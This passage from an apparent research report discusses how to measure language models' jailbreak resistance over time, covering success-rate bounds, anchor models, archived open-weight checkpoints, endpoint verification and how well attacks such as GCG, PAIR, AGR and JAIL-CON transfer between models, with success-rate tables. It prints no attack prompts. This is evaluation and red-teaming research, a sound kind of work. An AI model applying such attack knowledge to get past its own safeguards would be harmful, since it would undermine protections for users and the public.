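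Chance also affects test results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports an experiment that collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. This variation partly averages out over many requests. By the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, a tester needs about 150 requests in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 25%.

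### Why averages break the bound

Many studies report the average success rate over all their attacks, which falls when weaker attacks are added. Suppose the one attack available in 2024 succeeds on 40% of requests to the old model, and two newer attacks would each succeed on 10%. The old model's average over all three would be 20%. A new model that averages 25% under the same three attacks would be less robust by this measure, even though 25% is below the old model's recorded 40%.

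The effect can be large in real data. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same tests as Franco's study, also reports roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 that used fixed ways of disguising a request. Only 80 of those attempts succeeded. Pooling all 50,000 with the 15,652 persuasion and search attempts would lower the success rate from 5.76% to about 1.5% with no change in the model.

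An average can also hide a serious weakness. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average success rate was 9.13%, and half of the attacks never succeeded. But one succeeded on 82% of requests, so an attacker who tried all 30 would succeed on at least that share.

The highest rate for any single attack does satisfy the bound, since adding attacks can't lower a maximum. But it can be much lower than the combined rate. In Goodfellow's example, one attack works only on the first of two images and another works only on the second. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both has a combined rate of 100%.

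When a study gives only a separate success rate for each attack, the combined rate is at least the highest of them and at most their sum. If three attacks succeed on 25%, 20% and 15% of requests, the combined rate is between 25% and 60%. That range is too wide to show whether the model is more or less resistant than an older one that scored 40%.

Researchers who attack image classifiers have warned about this kind of reporting for years. *RobustBench* (2020) lists averaging results over attacks among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that reporting a separate rate for each attack leads to unhelpful findings, such as one defence doing better against one attack and a second doing better against another.

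### Anchor models

If the new model scores 55%, a tester who wants to conclude more than the bound has to estimate how much stronger the attacks have become. An anchor model, which is a third model tested against both the old attacks and today's, can help.

Suppose an anchor scored 30% in 2024 and scores 50% under today's attacks. Its odds of giving a harmful answer have risen from 30:70 to 50:50, a factor of 2.33. If today's attacks would raise the old model's odds by the same factor, those odds would go from 40:60 to about 61:39, for an estimated score of 61%. The new model scores 55%, so it looks slightly more robust.

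This calculation assumes that the newer attacks affect the old model as much as the anchor, but there is good evidence that attacks can affect models very differently. In tests by Fang and colleagues, one version of JAIL-CON succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, all requests to Qwen3-14B and none to GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who used GPT-OSS-120B as the anchor would have concluded that this attack added nothing.

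A different anchor can reverse the result. If the anchor's score had risen from 30% to only 35%, the estimate for the old model would be 46%, and the new model would look less robust. It is safer to use several anchors, preferably ones that resemble the old model in size and safety training, and to draw a conclusion only if their results agree.

The estimate also combines the chance errors of three measured rates. If each test has 100 requests and those errors are treated as independent, the 95% range around the 61% estimate is about 43% to 76%. A new score of 55% is well inside that range.

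An anchor must be the same system in both periods, which is easiest to ensure by running an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware. If a provider has patched the anchor, today's attacks will look weaker than they are, and the estimate for the old model will be too low. The anchor's score also needs room to rise and fall. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or for the newer models from the same companies, so universal jailbreak counts for either model could not be used to tell how much the attacks had improved.

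MLCommons similarly uses a fixed reference system. Maple and colleagues divide each system's rate of unsafe answers by the reference system's rate and turn the ratio into a grade. With the anchor as the reference, the old model in the example would have a ratio of 40/30, or 1.33, and the new one 55/50, or 1.10. Both would be graded "Good", which covers ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing by a reference removes only the judge's errors that affect all systems alike. To link two releases of the benchmark in this way, MLCommons would have to run the same reference system in both.

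### Linking partly overlapping tests

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare candidates who took different exams. In a method called test equating, they can include some of the same questions in both exams, or have some candidates take both, and use the overlap to put all the results on one scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for tests of AI capability. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that

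score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. They then looked for the values that best fitted all the scores together. Adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predictions, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0.

For jailbreaks, C can stand for the strength of a set of attacks and D for a model's resistance. If α is 1 and the anchor's resistance is 0, the formula reproduces the odds calculation above. The anchor's scores then put the strength of the attacks at −0.85 in 2024 and 0 today. With those values fixed, one score is enough to place each of the other models on the scale.

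| Model | Attacks of 2024 | Today's attacks | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Old model | 40% | 61% (estimate) | −0.44 |
| New model | 34% (estimate) | 55% | −0.20 |

A tester can check the 34% because the new model and the 2024 attacks are both still available. If the real figure is 20%, the single scale has failed, perhaps because the developer trained the new model against the old attacks. If the tester then ignored the anchor and linked the two models only through their scores on the old attacks, the estimate for the old model under today's attacks would rise from 61% to 77%, making the new model's progress look much larger.

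Item response models apply the same idea to individual questions instead of whole tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted one to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and its "discrimination", which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Models can then be placed on the same scale even if they answered different questions. An old model's saved answers could be enough to place it on that scale if other models had answered the same questions.

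The method depends heavily on the assumption that one number can describe a model's safety, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one number is not enough. A single scale fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three scales, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The two benchmarks behind the contextual harm scale are the only two that score answers by matching phrases, so that scale may partly reflect the scoring method.

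A scale for refusals alone might work better. Models ranked very similarly on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. But this doesn't show that one scale would work for jailbreaks, because the same model can resist one attack completely and fail under another.

Jailbreak studies also cover few models, which makes the estimates unstable. JailMeter, for example, had only 12. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted their statistical model to each half separately. The 25 AdvBench questions that separated models best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions about which values were plausible raised this to 68%.

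If an attack almost never works on current models, testers will also have little evidence of how well it would have worked on an older one. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

Linking can therefore suggest which way an undecided comparison leans, but the bound is much stronger evidence when it applies. The bound also provides a check on linking. If linking gave an estimate below 40% for the old model under today's attacks, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

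### Testing every model at release

Testers can avoid estimating missing scores if they test every model at release with the best attacks available at the time and compare those results. Timm and colleagues plan to add new models to their leaderboard as they come out and revise their methods from time to time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems.

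This approach shows how hard each new model was to break when it came out, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release or use it. But the scores depend on both the strength of the attacks and the resistance of the model. Suppose that both rise by 1 every year on the scale used above. Each new model will then score the same at release, say 40%, even though it would score only about 20% under the previous year's attacks. Davies describes a similar race, in which the institute's testers develop more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improve.

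The institute has broken every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail result would show no change over time. The time an expert needs to break a system is more informative. Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, between two tests that were both about biological misuse.

The reasoning behind the bound also applies to the time needed to break a system. The testers broke the older system with a public attack that they could still use today, so breaking it again should take no more than about 10 minutes. Better attackers therefore can't explain why the newer system took seven hours. If the time had instead fallen from seven hours to 10 minutes, the cause could have been weaker safeguards or better attacks.

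The 40-fold rise is good evidence that the newer system was harder to break, but it may not measure one company's progress. The institute doesn't say whether the same company made both systems, and it found large differences between recent systems from different companies. Luck also affects how long a single search takes.

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. If they change their methods, a higher cost for the next Grok model could come from better safeguards or from a less efficient search. To tell which, they could run both the old and new methods on a few models that are still available. Keeping the old attacks in every later test would also let them use the minimum costs for Claude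 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after those models retire.

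## Archived open-weight checkpoints as substitutes

Anyone who kept the checkpoint (the saved parameters) of an open-weight model from 2024 can load it and run the attacks of 2026 on it, so measuring its resistance doesn't require a bound or an anchor. Once a provider retires a closed model of the same age, a researcher might test the open one instead. For the test to be accurate, the archived copy has to behave as the model did in 2024. The result applies to the closed model only if the two models resisted attacks in similar ways.

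### What to save with the weights

An archive needs more than weights for a faithful re-test, because other files and settings also determine what goes into the model and what comes out. It needs all of the following.

| What to save | Why it matters for a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| File hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) | Two testers with the same hash have the same weights |
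| Tokenizer | It splits the prompt into tokens, and a different split is a different input |
| Chat template | It marks which words come from the user and which from the model |
| System prompt | It can tell the model to refuse more or less |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can tip a borderline request either way |
| Software version and hardware | Both can slightly alter the calculation |
| Sampling settings, length limit and thinking level | They affect how varied, complete and careful the answers are |

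A repository name is not enough to identify the weights, because a developer can replace the files under it. For each model tested, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) records a "pinned revision", which points to one fixed version of the files. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that researchers note where and when they downloaded the model, and keep a copy in case the developer withdraws it.

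The chat template is easy to overlook and probably matters more for jailbreak tests than for most others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) explains that the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones is closely tied to the template. Without the template, a tester's prompts look unlike the conversations in which the model learned to refuse, so the model might seem much easier to jailbreak than it was. Fan and colleagues had to leave out two model families, InternLM and ChatGLM, because their templates did not work with the tests.

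Researchers also need to report numerical precision exactly. Fan and colleagues stored every model's weights in 4 bits, but they ran the calculations for Google's Gemma models in a different 16-bit format from the other models, because newer Gemma models were unstable in the format used for the rest. Reporting only "16 bits" for the calculations would not be enough to repeat the work.

Default sampling settings differ from model to model. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026), the small Llama models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the small Qwen models at 0.7, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini always chose the most likely token. If a model reasons before it answers, the record should include its thinking level as well as its sampling settings, because Timm and colleagues report that higher thinking levels generally make models harder to jailbreak.

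A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but the file may never have worked. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about compressed models in public registries that don't work. An archive would be safer if it held the developer's original files, along with a few dozen prompts and the model's answers from the time. A later tester could then rerun those prompts to check the whole setup before testing jailbreaks.

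### Why a hosted copy is not enough

Large models need expensive hardware, so many researchers pay a hosting company to run them. Pal ran models with fewer than 8 billion parameters on a free Google service and accessed the larger ones through OpenRouter. But as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, the model name on a hosted endpoint is the host's claim, without cryptographic proof of which model is running.

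Outsiders can check the claim when the weights are public. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from hosted endpoints and from Meta's released weights, then measured how far apart the two sets were. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Write k(a, b) for that count, p and p′ for two answers from the reference weights, and q and q′ for two from the endpoint. The distance is

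average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q).

If the endpoint serves the reference weights, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to 0. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 90 positions, two endpoint answers match at 110, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 80. The distance is then 90 + 110 − 2 × 80 = 40. To check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the researchers simulate the distances they would get if both samples came from the same model.

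"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version, since both are normal ways to run a model. Eleven failed, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. None failed at Microsoft Azure or Together AI. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together AI. Each check cost less than a dollar.

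Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Perplexity's answers also seemed less varied than those from the reference weights, so a jailbreak test with many tries could score lower on such an endpoint than on the weights themselves. This is an inference, because Gao and colleagues used encyclopedia passages, coding problems and ordinary instructions, and did not measure refusals.

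A host that passes a test once can still change the model it serves later. Together AI passed every test in 2024 but redirected one of its Mistral models in 2026, and the researchers who monitored 189 endpoints suspected changes at several other hosts. Michaelov and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that services hosting open-weight models solve the problem of unstable versions. These services can provide a stable version, but testers still have to check that they are getting it.

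Newer tools measure the mismatch. *DiFR* (2025) compares about 500,000 tokens from each host with the output of a local copy. *Token Arena* (2026) gives each endpoint a fidelity score out of 100, based on 1,024 fixed prompts, and labels any endpoint scoring below 95 "quantized or modified". *DiFR* cautions that a poor result can have a benign cause, such as a different chat template. A different template still matters for jailbreak research, however, because it can affect whether the model refuses.

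Resellers are an even less reliable way to reach an old model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own versions. If a reseller still lists a closed model after its retirement, it may be serving a different model under that name.

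A tester who runs the weights on their own machine avoids these problems and can also rule out a provider's moderation layer as the cause of a refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, used three self-hosted models for part of its experiments for this reason.

### Two studies of open model families

An archive of open models allowed Fan and colleagues to give the same questions to three successive generations from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They tested the 12 models on five benchmarks of 200 questions each, with three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse.

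The audit tested truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusal, but it did not measure jailbreak resistance because it used no attacks meant to get past a model's training. The closest test to a jailbreak was a variant of XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In this variant, the models answered yes or no to whether a request called for a refusal, and the researchers scored the answers against labels derived from the type of request.

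| Family | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 51.6% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Gemma | 64.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Mistral | 73.5% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |

Yi and Gemma improved, Qwen got worse, and Mistral changed little. Size may explain part of this, because the Yi and Gemma models grew over the three generations while the Qwen and Mistral models stayed at about 7 billion parameters. Size can't explain all of it, since Yi gained 13.6 points between two versions of the same size.

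Fan and colleagues kept the totals for each test but not the individual answers, which prevents some useful re-analysis, such as comparing two generations question by question. Anyone with the 12 checkpoints and the settings can run the questions again, whereas the loss would be permanent for a retired closed model.

Pal measured jailbreaks, but compared models of different sizes rather than different generations. The study gave each of 12 models 400 harmful requests, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak prompts.

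| Model | Plain request | Inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |

The larger models resisted jailbreaks far better. Some answers counted as successful jailbreaks of the smallest models were merely confused, and the judge agreed with a human reviewer less often on those models. Under the strictest correction, which removes every incoherent answer from the count, the attack success rate is still 39.7% for the smallest Qwen model and 11.2% for the largest.

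Pal acknowledges a bigger weakness, which is that the comparison mixes model size with how each model was served. Pal ran the Qwen and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters locally in 4-bit form, but ran the largest on hosted endpoints with the hosts' own settings. Running one model both ways would show how much serving affects the results. Pal did not do this, but others still can because the weights are public.

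The most useful study of progress over time would combine the two designs by running archived generations of one model family, all the same size, on the same machine and attacking them with methods from 2026. Liu and colleagues came close with their tests of Llama and Qwen, but all three of their attacks date from 2023.

### The dispute over closed models in science

Some researchers argue that science should rely on open models wherever possible, whatever the question. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, proposed that reviewers should not demand a comparison with any model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. Rogers requires more than public weights for a model to count as open. Others must be able to download the model, run it offline and share it after the developer has stopped offering it, and the developer must document the training data for each version.

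Several of Rogers's arguments apply directly to jailbreaks. A company can fix a reported failure before the paper about it appears, so the work is soon out of date and may only help the company hide the symptom. A company can also train on test questions that researchers send it, which makes the benchmark unreliable for that company's later models. Nobody outside the company knows which changes lead to a new version number. Rogers guessed in 2023 that companies were continually changing at least their filters as users tried to get around them.

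Silent updates and retirement don't affect an archived checkpoint. Running 2026 attacks on a model that a researcher saved in 2024 doesn't change its weights, so testers can repeat the test without making it less fair.

Michaelov and colleagues make a more systematic case, with three objections to closed models. The system behind a name may change or disappear. Outsiders can't tell whether the language model or another part of the product, such as a filter, produced a result. They also see only text, without the probabilities and internal states that many methods need. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can support evaluations and comparisons "only in principle", and that reviewers may reject a paper that doesn't address these problems. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that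 psychology researchers prefer open models and standardise what papers report.

Even a careful test of an open-weight model such as Llama doesn't show how well a closed product resisted attack. A psychologist who needs some language model to sort survey answers can choose an open one, but a jailbreak tester who wants to know whether the public could get dangerous instructions from ChatGPT has to test ChatGPT.

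Both sides accept more of this than their main claims suggest. Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary". Michaelov and colleagues say that research on possible harms should study the systems people currently use, and that even a single demonstration can matter. They also accept that researchers could compare closed models as complete products if versions were stable and the researchers didn't claim to know why one did better.

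How much a test of a closed model can prove is still disputed. One working jailbreak, recorded with a date and a transcript, proves that somebody could break the system that day, even if the model is later retired. A claim that the company's models have improved since 2024 needs much more evidence. An open substitute would be most welcome for this kind of claim, because the closed model needed for the comparison is often no longer available.

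### Similar training and similar capability

A tester who substitutes an open model from 2024 for a closed one has to assume that the two had similar safety training and capability. The evidence on safety training is mixed, but most of it points to a gap. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 26 closed models with 46 open-weight ones and found a median violation rate of 23.7% for the closed models and 72.8% for the open ones.

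*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful requests written as verse and found no systematic advantage for closed models. The attack succeeded every time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, both closed models. The paper concludes that a provider's safety work matters more than whether the weights are public. If so, no single open model can represent the closed models of 2024 as a group.

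The gap between open and closed models has probably changed, so measuring it today may not be enough to correct for it. In the health robot study, the only closed model that did as badly as the worst open ones was the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5, at 93.3%. Closed models may have pulled ahead since then. If so, a correction based on 2026 models would make the closed models of 2024 look too safe.

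Matching models by capability is also hard, because capability scores depend on who runs the test. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* lists results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from CAISI, the US government's testing body. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Opus 4.6 had scored about 69% in the official results for the same puzzles.

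Even a substitute with exactly the same capability as the original model would not help much. Davies compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance in an attack competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Gray Swan. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Pal's results also support avoiding very small models as substitutes.

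### Similar trends

An open model family could perhaps stand in for a closed one with different scores if both improved at about the same pace. That would require a common cause. Growing capability was the obvious candidate, but the large gains in jailbreak resistance have come mainly from companies' own investment in safeguards. Davies says that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognise harmful requests and stop falling for tricks.

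Companies invest different amounts in jailbreak resistance, and those amounts can change in a few months. The institute's testers needed about 30 minutes to break the latest model from some providers and about five hours for others. Researchers can therefore infer little from one company's archive about how quickly resistance is changing at another, whether the models are open or closed.

The open families also differ from one another. In the audit's refusal test, Yi gained 23 points over three generations and Qwen lost about 10. A researcher who used Yi as the substitute would infer that closed models had improved, while one who used Qwen would infer that they had worsened.

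### Attacks that transfer

If the same attacks broke open and closed models, an open checkpoint could at least show which attacks would have worked on a closed model. Researchers have often tested this by building an attack on an open model and sending the finished prompts to a closed one. *JailBound* (2026) and *TAO-Attack* (2026) each introduce a new attack of this kind. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces another, AGR, and compares it with six older ones, including PAIR and GCG, which searches automatically for a string of characters to add to the request.

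| Attack | Built on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| GCG | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 18.7% |
| AGR | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| GCG | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% |
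| AGR | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |

Attacks do transfer, but at rates from 2% to 82%, depending on the attack and the target. JailBound's prompts worked more often on other open models (41.2% on a small Llama model and 43.9% on a Gemma model) than on any of the three closed ones.

In the last row, TAO-Attack succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. If transfer depends this much on the target model, a success rate measured on a current closed model is a poor estimate of the rate on a retired one.

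Even a known transfer rate would not give the closed model's overall score. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share s of requests to the open model. Of the prompts that succeed there, a share t also works on the closed model, and of those that fail there, a share u works on the closed model anyway. The closed model's rate is then

s × t + (1 − s) × u.

Suppose 60% of jailbreak prompts succeed on the open model (s), and 30% of those also succeed on the closed model (t). Those prompts alone account for an 18% attack success rate on the closed model. Prompts that fail on the open model could add anywhere from 0 to 40 percentage points, depending on the share that work on the closed one (u). Transfer studies mostly measure t. The AGR study, for example, reused prompts that had succeeded on Qwen3-8B. To measure u, researchers would also have to send the closed model the prompts that failed on the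 open one, and they can't send either set to a retired model.

Whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another is easier to predict when the models are similar. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from three families. To measure the similarity of two models, they checked how often the same prompts, from a set of 10,000 harmless ones, were close neighbours in both models' internal calculations. Among the 380 pairings, the most similar models never showed weak transfer. Strong jailbreaks transferred between some dissimilar models but not others.

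This check requires access to both models' internal calculations, so an outsider can't run it on a closed model. But Angell and colleagues also made two models more alike by training one to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. If someone had saved enough ordinary answers from a closed model before its retirement, a researcher might be able to train an open model on them and get a closer substitute. The experiment used only open models, so it is unknown whether this would work for a closed one. The imitator would also lack any external filters used with the original.

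### Comparable safeguards

The assumption about safeguards is the weakest of the five. An open checkpoint lacks the classifiers, routing and account bans that protect a closed model, so using one as a substitute leaves out much of the progress the comparison was supposed to measure.

A tester can build a similar system from open components. The study *0%, 45%, or 99%* put three open guard models in front of its target models. Each guard either returned a fixed refusal or passed the request on unchanged, so a tester can distinguish the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. This setup can show how much a known filter adds to a known model's jailbreak resistance. It can't reproduce the filter that Anthropic or OpenAI was running in 2024, which neither company has published.

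Open weights also give an attacker more access than a closed product does. Timm and colleagues note that someone who holds the weights can interfere with the model while it runs, and Davies reports much less progress against attackers who can do that. A tester who substitutes an open model for a closed product should use only attacks that work through the prompt, since customers of the closed product can't attack it any other way.

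### Released weights and open relatives

A few closed models have later become open, which removes most of these assumptions. xAI has done this with Grok, but its first release, in March 2024, is of little use for jailbreak research because it was a base model. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes xAI's description of a model that had not been "fine-tuned for any particular task". It therefore had no trained refusals to break and was not the product that customers had used.

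In August 2025, xAI released a more useful set of weights under a licence that allows free use for research. Musk described the model as Grok 2.5, the company's best of 2024, but the download is named Grok 2, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Anyone comparing a new test with an old published score first has to establish which version the old score refers to.

With these xAI weights, a tester could run 2026 attacks on a leading commercial model from 2024 and compare the result with a current Grok model. That would come closer to the missing comparison than any test of Llama or Qwen. The result would still describe the weights without xAI's system prompt or filters, and it would show only xAI's progress.

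Hardware is another obstacle. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, the files take up about 500 GB, and running the model requires particular serving software and eight processors with at least 40 GB of memory each. Eight 40 GB processors hold only 320 GB, so a tester with the minimum hardware would have to round the weights to fewer bits, which could change the jailbreak score, or store some of them outside the processors' memory.

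Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February 2026, but xAI does not seem to have released them since.

Companies that keep their main models closed sometimes publish a separate open one, which may be built with some of the same methods. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models that process images and text with open ones, using the same developer's open model where there was one. For example, it paired Alibaba's closed Qwen-VL-Max with the open Qwen2-VL-7B. Attacks transferred better with this pairing than with random pairing.

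Models can differ in resistance even when attacks transfer better between them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested models as agents that carry out tasks with software. Direct attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was much less safe than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the JAIL-CON attack nearly always broke the closed GPT-5.1 but never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who used the open model to represent OpenAI's closed ones would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.2's resistance in the first case and greatly overestimated GPT-5.1's in the second.

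### Questions that checkpoints can answer

The table assumes that the tester has the original weights and the settings listed at the start, and runs the model on their own hardware.

| Question | Can a checkpoint answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How well does this 2024 open model resist the attacks of 2026? | Yes | The weights can't have changed |
| Did later generations of an open family resist better? | Yes | Every generation can face the same attacks, judge and settings |
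| How much does a particular open filter add? | Yes | The tester can switch it on and off |
| How much stronger have attacks become since 2024? | Partly | The increase may be different for other models |
| Did a hosted copy match the released weights when an old study used it? | Partly | Only if the study saved enough of its answers |
| Will an attack built on this model work on a closed one? | Partly | It supplies candidates, but someone has to try them while the closed model is available |
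| How well did Grok 2.5 resist jailbreaks as a product? | Partly | The weights are public, but the original filters and instructions are not |
| How would a retired GPT-4 or Claude model resist the attacks of 2026? | No | Training, safeguards and transfer all differ too much |
| Did one closed developer improve faster than another? | No | Progress depends on each company's own effort |
| Did a patch or better training lower a closed product's score? | No | The checkpoint contains neither the patch nor the product |
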